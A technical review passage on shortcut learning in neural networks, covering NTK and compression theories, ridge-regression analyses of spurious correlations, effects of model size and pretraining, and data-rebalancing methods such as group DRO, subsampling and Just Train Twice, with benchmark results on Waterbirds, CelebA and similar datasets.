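Lim and colleagues propose that shortcuts correspond to the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) with the largest eigenvalues. With squared-error loss, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. For a linear network on clustered data, λ is the average variance within clusters plus a term that grows with a cluster's share of the data and its distance from the origin. Directions belonging to the majority's clusters therefore tend to have larger eigenvalues.

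The table adds eigenvalues and a smaller variance to the example of orthogonal clusters from the section on scale:

| Variance within clusters | Eigenvalue, 45% cluster | Eigenvalue, 5% cluster | Final weight, 45% cluster | Final weight, 5% cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

When the examples within each cluster vary little, the network learns the larger cluster's direction almost eight times as fast, but the final weights are similar. When they vary more, the speeds differ little, but the final weights are very unequal. A feature's eigenvalue therefore determines how soon the network learns it, but not by itself how much the trained network relies on it. Lim and colleagues criticise Hermann's theory for assuming little variation, since the examples within real clusters differ considerably.

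In an experiment from *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour quickly but later relied mainly on the digit. Adding random noise to the inputs increased the network's reliance on colour, although the noise carried no information about the label.

To apply their account to real images, Lim and colleagues define a label's availability as

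A(g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖²·‖K‖),

where g is the vector of labels for a sample of training examples and K is the network's kernel on those examples. The value is high when the labels align with the leading eigenfunctions. They predicted that "shortcut labels" would have a higher availability than the true ones.

The evidence from Waterbirds is weak. After examining a ResNet-18's test predictions, the researchers chose a shortcut label that was positive for waterbirds on water and negative for everything else. The network's predictions matched this label 83% of the time and the true label 82% of the time. The shortcut label's availability averaged 0.015 higher over five runs with the standard loss, but the reported uncertainty was ±0.045. The difference was clearer on coloured digits, at 0.098 ± 0.013.

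The measure failed in another Waterbirds experiment, which used smaller birds and a network without pretraining. The network's predictions followed the background more closely than the bird, but the background label had lower availability than the true label. Lim and colleagues found that the network had first learned to classify every picture as a landbird. That prediction was slightly closer to the true labels than to the background labels, which raised the availability of the true labels.

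### How more data can change the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a compression problem in which a sender has to transmit the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a classifier and then supplies the information needed to recover the labels from its predictions. The expected total length in bits is

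L + N·h,

where L is the length of the classifier's description, N is the number of examples and h is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the classifier gives to the right label. A simple shortcut has a small L but a larger h than a perfect core feature, so it gives the shorter total only when N is small.

For example, a shortcut that is right 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits per label to encode. If a classifier based on a perfect core feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it has the shorter total description above about 1,230 examples. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, it leaves 0.29 bits per label, and the threshold rises to about 3,500 examples. More data favours the core feature because, when the majority fraction is fixed, the number of exceptions grows with the dataset. The weight-norm calculation in the section on scale changes in the same direction as k grows.

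If the core feature is noisy, the preferred solution can change again as the dataset grows. A complex combination of unreliable cues may predict the training labels better than the core feature. With enough data, the bits this combination saves on the labels exceed the bits needed to describe it. The core feature is then preferred only for datasets of intermediate size.

Marty and colleagues tested both changes with pictures of coloured digits, labelled by whether the digit was at least 5. In one task, the digit always predicted the label and the colour predicted it 75% of the time. In the other, they flipped 15% of the labels and made the colour uninformative by itself. Each picture in this task also had one of 100 random patterns along its edge, which determined whether red meant a positive or a negative label. The colour and pattern together predicted the label exactly, but a network had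 to memorise the patterns to use them.

The researchers estimated L by training networks on data in which only one type of feature was informative and adding up the extra loss before each network reached its final performance. A feature therefore counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. The researchers then trained networks with two hidden layers on datasets of different sizes and shuffled each feature in turn to measure how much accuracy depended on it.

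In the first task, the networks switched from relying mainly on colour to mainly on the digit as the dataset grew. In the second, their reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate dataset size, then fell as they began to use the patterns. Across versions with different amounts of noise and numbers of patterns, the predicted and observed dataset sizes for these changes had a correlation of 0.976.

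This correlation is less surprising because the estimates of L come from the learning curves of similar networks. It is good evidence that, at least for small networks and simple images, how fast networks learn each feature separately predicts which one they prefer when the features compete. It does not show that networks minimise description length. The networks also switched features gradually, whereas an ideal compressor would switch abruptly. The later switch to unreliable cues depends on noise in the core feature. If the core feature determines the label, other cues cannot further reduce the bits per label, so the theory gives no reason for more data to favour a more complex shortcut.

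## What parameters, regularisation and pretraining change

Memorising exceptions takes parameters, but smaller models are not necessarily safer, because models of different sizes often also differ in regularisation and pretraining. Regularisation, usually a penalty on large weights, limits how closely a model of any size fits its training data. Pretraining determines which features a model can already extract when it starts on a new task, and larger models often have better pretrained features. Theory can separate the effect of the number of parameters from that of the penalty in simple models, but the evidence on pretraining comes from experiments.

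### A penalty moves weight onto the shortcut

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyses it on data with d inputs, half for the core feature and half for the shortcut. The label is a weighted sum of the core inputs plus random noise, so the shortcut adds no information about the label once the core feature is known.

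To measure shortcut use, they combine the shortcut part of one example with the core part of another, such as the blue background from a picture of a boat with the truck from another picture. Their measure C is the covariance between the model's output on this mixture and the label of the example that supplied the shortcut. C is zero if the model ignores the background.

Without a penalty, and with enough examples to determine all the weights, the expected value of C is zero, because the fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error that depends only on the label noise and averages to zero. In a single dataset the shortcut still gets some weight by chance, but with many more examples than inputs, C is at most on the order of log d/√d.

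With a penalty, C is close to

θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ

when n and d are large. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, θ contains the true weights (zero on the shortcut), and P keeps only the shortcut's coordinates. The vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ contains the weights that ridge regression would learn from unlimited data with a penalty of τ, and Σθ lists each input's covariance with the label. The effective penalty τ solves

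1 − λ/τ = (1/n)·Σⱼ vⱼ/(vⱼ + τ),

where n is the number of examples and the vⱼ are the eigenvalues of Σ, the variances of the data along its principal directions. With many more examples than inputs, τ is close to λ. With fewer examples than inputs, it stays above zero even as λ approaches zero.

The smallest useful case has one core input and one shortcut input, each with a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.9 between them, and a label equal to the core input. If both inputs take only the values +1 and −1, this correlation corresponds to p = 0.95, as in Waterbirds. The table gives each feature's contribution to the output (its weight times its scale), first for equal scales and then with the shortcut multiplied by B = 10:

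| Effective penalty τ | Core, equal scales | Shortcut, equal scales | Core, B = 10 | Shortcut, B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The penalty shrinks the weights along each principal direction by a factor of v/(v + τ), where v is the variance in that direction. With equal scales, the sum of the two inputs varies a lot (v = 1.9) and their difference varies little (v = 0.1). The true weights (1, 0) are made up of (0.5, 0.5) along the sum and (0.5, −0.5) along the difference. At τ = 0.1 the first part keeps 95% of its length and the second keeps half, which gives weights of (0.725, 0.225). The shortcut gets some weight because the data contain little variation that distinguishes it from the core feature, and the penalty shrinks weights most in directions with little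 variation.

A penalty of 0.1 would not make this model misclassify any examples. On a minority example of class +1, the output is 0.73 − 0.23 = 0.50 with equal scales and 0.35 with B = 10, so the sign is correct in both cases. With B = 10 and τ = 1, the output is about −0.58, and the model misclassifies every minority example.

As the penalty grows very large, C falls to zero because all the model's outputs shrink. This does not make a classifier safer, because the sign of its output depends only on the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's. With equal scales, that ratio is 31% at τ = 0.1 and 88% at τ = 10.

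*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that logistic regression with the same kind of penalty also prefers high-variance directions, so the preference does not depend on squared error. If vⱼ is the variance of the data along direction j, and cⱼ is the weight along that direction times the standard deviation, the penalty equals λ·Σⱼ cⱼ²/vⱼ. A contribution of a given size is therefore penalised less in a direction with more variance. As λ approaches zero on separable data, the solution approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the same preference. Whitening removes the preference by giving every direction the same variance, as a later section explains.

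### Which shortcuts gain most

Bombari and Mondelli use the spectrum of the shortcut's covariance matrix, meaning its set of eigenvalues, to describe how simple a shortcut is. A background is simple if a few patterns account for most of its variation, so that a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. For small penalties, they prove that C is at most proportional to

τ·(v_max − s_min)/s_min,

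where v_max is the shortcut's largest eigenvalue and s_min is the smallest variance it keeps, in any direction, once the core feature is known. A small s_min means that the core feature almost determines some part of the shortcut.

Multiplying the whole shortcut by 10 multiplies both quantities by 100 and leaves the bound unchanged, although the table shows that C itself rises. The bound therefore depends on how unevenly the shortcut varies and how closely it follows the core feature, but not on its overall scale.

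Bombari and Mondelli tested the effect of the spectrum using CIFAR-10 images of boats and trucks. They evened out the variation in the backgrounds to different degrees and trained a linear model and a random-features model on each version, with λ = 1. The more a single pattern dominated the backgrounds, the higher C was and the lower the ordinary test loss. They measured this dominance as the largest eigenvalue divided by the total variance, so greater background variation could not explain the trend.

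### The best penalty for ordinary test loss

A developer usually chooses the penalty that gives the lowest loss on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, this penalty lies in a range where C is positive and increases with the penalty.

The test loss starts to fall as soon as the penalty τ rises above zero. Shrinking the weights introduces an error that grows with τ², but it reduces the error from fitting label noise in proportion to τ, and for a small enough τ the second effect is larger. C also rises from the start, and with enough examples it is still rising when the test loss turns back up. The test loss is already rising by the time τ reaches the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, while C keeps rising at least until τ reaches s_min, which cannot be smaller than that eigenvalue. In the two-input example with equal scales,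 the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1, s_min is 0.19, and C peaks at τ = 0.44.

The theorem assumes that the core inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance. For many independent pairs of inputs like the one in the example, with label noise as large as the signal, its condition also requires more than 4,000 examples per input, whereas CIFAR-10 has about 17 per input. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 10 examples per input, the paper's formula for the test loss still gives a minimum at τ ≈ 0.11, far below the peak of C. At that minimum, the penalty lowers the loss by about 3% and gives the shortcut about a third as much weight as the core feature.

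This trade-off exists only because of the label noise. If the core feature determined the label exactly and the sample were large enough, training without a penalty would give both the lowest test loss and the least shortcut use.

### What the number of parameters adds

A linear model has one weight per input, so its size cannot vary independently of the data. A random-features model, the kind described in the section on memorisation, can be any size. Here its M features are fixed random combinations of the inputs, each passed through a nonlinear function. Bombari and Mondelli prove that when M is much larger than the number of examples, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a penalty of

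(d/n)·(b/a) + (d/M)·(λ/a),

where a is the squared strength of the linear part of the nonlinear function and b is that of the rest.

The first term remains even when λ is zero. The nonlinear part of the features is almost unrelated from one example to the next, so it acts like the noise vectors in the section on scale. The model can use it to fit whatever the linear part leaves unexplained, and the solution with the smallest norm uses both parts to fit the data. This shrinks the linear part's weights, as if they had their own penalty.

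The number of parameters appears only in the second term. Once a model has far more parameters than it needs to fit all its training data, adding more only weakens the effect of an explicit penalty. If there is no such penalty, adding more has no effect. So in this theory, being overparameterised causes some shortcut use, but growing further doesn't add to it.

With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the built-in penalty is about 0.05 for the tanh function and 0.005 for a function that is closer to linear. In simulations without an explicit penalty, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the more linear function. A two-layer network trained on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks also had a positive C with almost no penalty. This agrees with the theory, although the theorem assumes fixed features and the network's features change during training.

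Nearer the threshold, the effect of model size can be less simple. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression on random linear combinations of the inputs, where some inputs vary only in one group. That group's test error can peak at particular model sizes, and in some settings it levels off above the other group's, so adding parameters does not close the gap. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) studies two groups that have the same inputs but follow different rules for the label. More parameters always reduce the minority's error in a nonlinear random-features model, but can increase it in a plain linear model when the labels have little noise. The group cannot be inferred from the inputs in that setting, so the results are of little use for understanding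 shortcuts.

### When a penalty protects the worst group

The ridge results seem to conflict with the advice to regularise more strongly when a model fails on a minority. The advice comes from experiments that also changed the training objective. In their 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group and so gives that group more weight. They trained a ResNet-50 with its default penalty of 0.0001 and with a much stronger one, 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA:

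| Dataset | Penalty | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | default | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | default | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Under standard training, the stronger penalty lowered worst-group accuracy, by almost 39 percentage points on Waterbirds. The ridge theory would suggest a decrease. Under group DRO, the stronger penalty raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets.

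In the two-input example, the effect of the penalty depends on the objective. Reweighting the groups equally removes the correlation between the inputs, and a penalty of 0.1 then shrinks the core weight to 0.91 and leaves the shortcut weight at 0.

In a large network the penalty also prevents memorisation, which plays no part in the ridge example. With the default penalty, the ResNet-50 fitted practically every training picture, so group DRO had little to correct. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the network could no longer fit every picture, and standard training misclassified most of the small group. Worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with standard training and 97.5% with group DRO. The benefit may not extend to every architecture, since a stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

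### Larger models under standard training

The section on memorisation described experiments in which large models did worse than small ones, but those experiments used reweighting. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested size under standard training. They varied the depth and width of ResNet, VGG and MobileNet on images and of BERT on MultiNLI, starting from either pretrained or random weights.

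Larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, going from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-152 reduced the error by about 18%. On two CelebA tasks, size made almost no difference. Models trained from scratch did worse than pretrained models, and their size made no difference on any of the tasks.

The larger pretrained networks more likely did better because they had learned better features for recognising birds or relating sentences than because they had more parameters. If the number of parameters helped by itself, the models trained from scratch should have improved too. The comparison is imperfect because Waterbirds may be too small for a network of any size to learn about birds from scratch. But larger models trained from scratch on CelebA, which has 162,770 training pictures, did not improve either.

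Better features do not help minority groups if the last layer uses them poorly. In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) attributed much of the failure on these groups to the last layer. They trained networks in the standard way, then either retrained only the last layer on data with fewer majority examples, or left the network unchanged and used a different decision threshold for each value of the shortcut. After such a correction, larger models could have better worst-group accuracy as well as better average accuracy. They concluded that standard training had already produced reasonable features. However, the threshold method requires the shortcut's value for every new example.

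Balancing the classes can change how model size affects worst-group accuracy, even though it ignores the shortcut. On Waterbirds, for example, it means giving landbirds and waterbirds equal influence, whatever their backgrounds. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, with and without class balancing. With a suitable balancing method, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy. The gain was up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, greater size made little difference or reduced worst-group accuracy. The reduction was largest on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where the shortcut is a mention of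 a group such as women or Muslims.

Worst-group accuracy did not consistently change direction at the point where models could fit all the training data. It kept improving well beyond that point on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell slightly on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham's ResNet experiments with balanced classes. Balancing made the benefit of size much larger on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it raised the accuracy of all the models without changing the trend. They found a clearer benefit of size on CelebA with ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, so the architecture or its pretraining also matters.

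### Shortcuts learned in pretraining

Pretraining can also teach a model shortcuts. The clearest evidence comes from vision-language models that classify pictures by comparing them with written descriptions of the classes. These models get no training on the task, so any shortcut they use must come from pretraining. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 such models, with up to 3.6 billion parameters, on ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to tell city cars from country cars, and the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can both serve as shortcuts.

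Across all the models, the number of parameters had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Larger models often have more training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size:

| Benchmark | Average change with a larger model | Comparisons where the larger model was better / worse |
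|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 / 1 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | −0.56 points | 10 / 16 |
| UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy | −4.22 points | 12 / 13 |

The average drop on UrbanCars is weak evidence that increasing model size is harmful, because the 26 comparisons come from only 11 families of matched models and the results within a family vary widely. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the model grew. The table does show that a reliable gain on ImageNet need not bring any gain for the worst group.

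On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for pictures where the background and the object both matched the car, but 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Larger models may therefore have become better at using context as well as at recognising cars, and using context helps only when it matches the car.

Language models show no simple benefit from size either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3 billion, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters after further training on data with built-in shortcuts. On one instruction-following task, accuracy fell with size after training on example answers (33.8%, 33.4% and 31.4%), but rose with size after training on pairs of better and worse answers (35.8%, 37.2% and 38.2%). These differences are small, and they concern overall accuracy on the task, not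 accuracy on a minority group.

In the vision-language study, the amount of pretraining data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did. The correlation was 0.57 on CelebA, 0.41 on UrbanCars, and 0.54 on UrbanCars pictures where both shortcuts were wrong. How the data is selected seems to matter too. Models trained on a filtered set of about 2 billion captioned pictures averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different models, so some of it may be due to architecture. Among models of the same type, larger and more carefully selected datasets still tended to give better worst-group accuracy.

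## Rebalancing the training data

A shortcut is useful in training because the majority group outnumbers the minority, so an obvious remedy is to change the balance. The simplest way is to reweight the loss, usually so that all groups count equally. The weights influence which training examples a model misclassifies when it is too small to fit them all, but their effect can disappear in a model large enough to fit every example.

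### Why the weights wear off

With the exponential loss exp(−m), giving an example a weight of c has the same effect as subtracting log c from its margin, because

c·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log c)).

An example with a weight of 99 therefore needs 4.6 units more margin to reach the same loss as an example with a weight of 1. This matters when margins are around 1, but on separable data margins grow without limit, and a fixed gap of 4.6 eventually has no effect on the direction of the model's weights. The weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same max-margin classifier, which depends only on where the training examples lie.

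The model from the section on scale shows how this happens. Suppose there are 990 majority and 10 minority examples, a core feature without noise, a shortcut of scale B = 2, and noise vectors of squared length D = 100. We add a penalty on the squared weight norm and gradually weaken it, so the margins grow. The table gives the shortcut's share of the majority margin. When this share is above 0.5, the model misclassifies new minority examples.

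| Majority margin | Shortcut's share, standard loss | Shortcut's share, minority weighted 99 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

At first, the reweighted groups have equal and opposite effects on the shortcut, which cancel out. But the extra weight also makes the model memorise the ten exceptions faster. Once the noise has given these examples larger margins than the majority, their influence weakens and the model relies more on the shortcut. Early stopping and strong regularisation keep the model close to the state shown in the top rows of the table, where reweighting still has an effect.

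Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weighting also fades in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network called dogs. After 1,000 epochs, they had no clear effect on that number. A BERT model took more than 100 epochs to reach this point. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, so the weights may still have an effect when training stops.

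Penalising the squared model parameters restored part of the effect of weighting the examples, but dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units and does not penalise large parameters, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out that the influence of the example weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, and that there is no principled way to choose that strength. They weighted classes rather than groups in their experiments, but the argument about margins is the same for both.

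The theory for nonlinear networks is weaker. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) proves that as the regularisation penalty shrinks to zero, training reaches the largest possible margin regardless of the importance weights. But different networks could share that margin, and the importance weights still appear in the paper's bound on test error for a finite sample.

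### Deleting majority examples

Subsampling randomly deletes examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains the model with the ordinary average loss. It requires a group label for every training example. In CelebA the smallest group has 1,387 pictures, so subsampling the four groups leaves 5,548 pictures, or 3.4% of the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues found in 2020 that a large network trained on a subsample of 3.4% of the training data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small reweighted network. The two networks' average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size, so larger models had lower worst-group error on CelebA, Waterbirds and the synthetic data.

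Unlike reweighting, deleting examples changes which points the max-margin classifier has to fit. The earlier count of memorised examples shows why this helps when the core feature is noisy. With all 3,000 examples, a classifier that used the core feature had to memorise about 476, and one that used the shortcut had to memorise 300. After subsampling to 300 majority and 300 minority examples, using the core feature leaves about 95 to memorise, while using the shortcut still leaves 300.

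Subsampling also works in the table's example, where the core feature has no noise. With ten examples in each group, any use of the shortcut helps one group exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the max-margin classifier gives it no weight. But if we allow the classifier to memorise majority examples too, the core feature's contribution to the margin falls from 0.39 to 0.17. This is a drawback of discarding data: the classifier needs little weight to memorise the few examples left, so it relies less on general features.

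### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO, the method Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019, keeps all the data and adjusts a weight for each group during training to reduce the loss of the worst group. At each step, the algorithm draws a group, picks an example from it, and multiplies the group's weight by exp(η·loss), where η is a step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight. A group with a high loss therefore gains influence until its loss falls. The method needs group labels for all training examples and for the validation examples used to choose its settings.

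As an earlier section reported, group DRO needs a strong penalty or some other way to keep the network from fitting every training picture. Stopping training early also works. After a small, fixed number of epochs, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for standard training.

A small group can still have a low training loss and a high test loss. To account for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

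They also compared group DRO with fixed weights that made the groups count equally, tuning the penalty and the stopping time for both. Group DRO beat fixed weights by 3.4 percentage points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut is a negation word in the hypothesis, group DRO reached 77.7% and fixed weights reached 64.8%, slightly less than standard training, seemingly because they overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

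### Just Train Twice

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's own mistakes instead:

1. Train a model in the standard way for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on the full dataset, with each of those examples repeated a fixed number of times.

Training of the first model has to stop early, because a model that fits all the training data makes no mistakes to collect. The method also assumes that the model learns the shortcut first, so that its mistakes come mostly from the minority. This assumption fails for Qiu and colleagues' staircase functions, described earlier.

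On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points over standard training, which closed 75% of the gap between standard training and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The method uses no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings, including T and the number of repetitions, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They call this validation set essential.

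### Simple balancing under equal tuning

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested how much of these gains comes from the methods and how much from tuning. On the same four datasets, they ran each method with 50 random combinations of settings, five times per combination. They compared standard training, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four simple baselines, which balance classes or groups by reweighting or subsampling. They reweighted by drawing examples from each class or group equally often instead of multiplying the loss by a weight.

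The third column of the table gives average worst-group accuracy when settings are chosen using labelled validation data. The last two columns give the change in percentage points under weak regularisation and when settings are chosen by average validation accuracy, respectively.

| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy | Weak regularisation | No validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
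| Standard training | no | 73.5% | −9.4 | −15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | −9.9 | −19.7 |
| Reweighting classes | no | 76.2% | −6.5 | −13.1 |
| Subsampling classes | no | 69.6% | −8.5 | −24.4 |
| Reweighting groups | yes | 78.4% | −12.0 | −17.2 |
| Subsampling groups | yes | 78.8% | −1.5 | −10.4 |
| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | −10.3 | −14.9 |

Just Train Twice beats standard training by only 0.6 points in this comparison, compared with 16.2 in the original paper, probably because standard training received the same tuning. Standard training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, whereas the 2019 experiments reported 41.1% with default settings. Much of a new method's apparent benefit can therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

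The fourth column is consistent with the theory. Subsampling groups hardly needs regularisation, while reweighting groups loses 12 points without it. The two methods become more alike when training with reweighting stops early, because the model has then seen the few minority examples many times but only part of the majority. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best group-reweighted model on CelebA had seen about 44% of the majority examples. Subsampling was also faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

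Most of group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it reached 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%. Negation words appear in only a small part of that dataset, so a model needs many other features to do well. Subsampling leaves about 9,100 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, which may be too few for the model to learn those features. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic when the shortcut affects only some of the data.

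### Memorisation-guided selection

Subsampling keeps a random subset of the majority examples, and needs labels to identify which examples are in the majority. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) tries to select a better subset without labels. It builds on the condition given earlier, that a network learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's strength times 2p − 1 exceeds the core feature's strength. At p = 0.95, the shortcut has to be only about 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. When the network learns the shortcut first, the loss on minority examples rises early in training.

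This is a problem for common ways of selecting data, which rank examples by how hard a model finds them. An ordinary gull may look "hard" only because it is in a forest. The 2026 method therefore measures the difficulty of the two features separately:

1. Train a first network and, after each epoch, give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. This strengthens its reliance on the shortcut.
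2. Freeze it and train a second network whose outputs are added to the logarithms of the first network's probabilities. The second network gains little by repeating what the first already predicts, so it has to look for other features.
3. Average each example's loss over the training of each network. This gives one score for the shortcut and one for the core feature.
4. Use the first network's losses to divide the examples into two clusters. Those with high losses are probably the minority.
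5. Fill the subset with randomly chosen examples from the high-loss cluster, then add examples from the other one. If the subset is large, add those with the easiest core features. If it is small, draw from every level of difficulty to preserve variety.

A new network then trains on the subset in the standard way, except that the classes are balanced. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 10% of the data. MetaShift is a collection of photographs sorted by context, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

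| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, classes balanced | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| All examples, groups balanced | 90.0% | 81.5% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| Random 10%, groups balanced | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Memorisation-guided 10% | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

The method does well without group labels in training, but the third row suggests that most of the gain on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B comes from finding the minority examples, since random selection does about as well once labels identify them. The difficulty of the core feature may matter more on the other two datasets, although results for the random subset of coloured digits varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points. Here too, discarding data reduced average accuracy, which fell on Waterbirds from 98.0% with the full dataset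 to 92.8%.

EL2N, an older score that measures the size of a model's errors early in training, shows how unreliable a single measure of difficulty can be. On Waterbirds, the 10% of examples with the highest scores gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%, and the 10% with the lowest gave 39.9%. On MetaShift the order was reversed, with 35.2% for the highest scores and 53.5% for the lowest.

The 2026 paper also describes a 2025 study by Mulchandani and Kim, who used group labels to delete examples that combine the shortcut with a difficult core feature. Removing a small fraction of the data this way considerably improved worst-group accuracy, which supports the idea that some majority examples do more harm than others.

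### When the minority has only eight examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods using very little data. They used nine versions of five image datasets, and in all but one version the smallest training groups had eight images each. They applied every method to a network that had already learned the shortcut.

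With correct group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine cases, by 1 to 49 percentage points. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, adds minority examples instead of deleting majority ones. An image generator alters each picture until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class has not changed, the generator has altered only something irrelevant, such as the background, and the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

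This method had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine cases. But its teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data that the other methods did not have, which gave it an advantage. Bender also helped develop the method, so the comparison is not fully independent. On one version of a tissue-image dataset, worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

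Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the group labels by clustering heat maps of the network's decisions. They could not obtain usable labels for four of the nine versions. In one of the others, group DRO did slightly better with the inferred labels than with the correct ones, averaging 64.2% accuracy across groups compared with 61.3%. They attribute such reversals to the validation sets, which had only two pictures per minority group. With two pictures, a model that is right 60% of the time scores at least as well as one that is right 80% of the time in about 54% of comparisons.

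### The dispute over validation labels

The main criticism of methods like Just Train Twice is that they avoid group labels in training but use them to choose the settings. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, describes this dependence as common and its removal as important for areas such as medicine. Idrissi and colleagues showed how much group labels matter for choosing settings. Standard training reached 73.5% with labels for the validation set alone, while group DRO reached only 65.6% with labels for the training set alone.

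Methods that infer the groups can also depend on the validation set. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that many of them do worse than standard training on CelebA if average validation accuracy determines when training stops. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that a method can depend on the validation set even without using its labels. One such method compares several classifiers by their disagreements, which works only if the set contains enough minority examples for them to disagree about.

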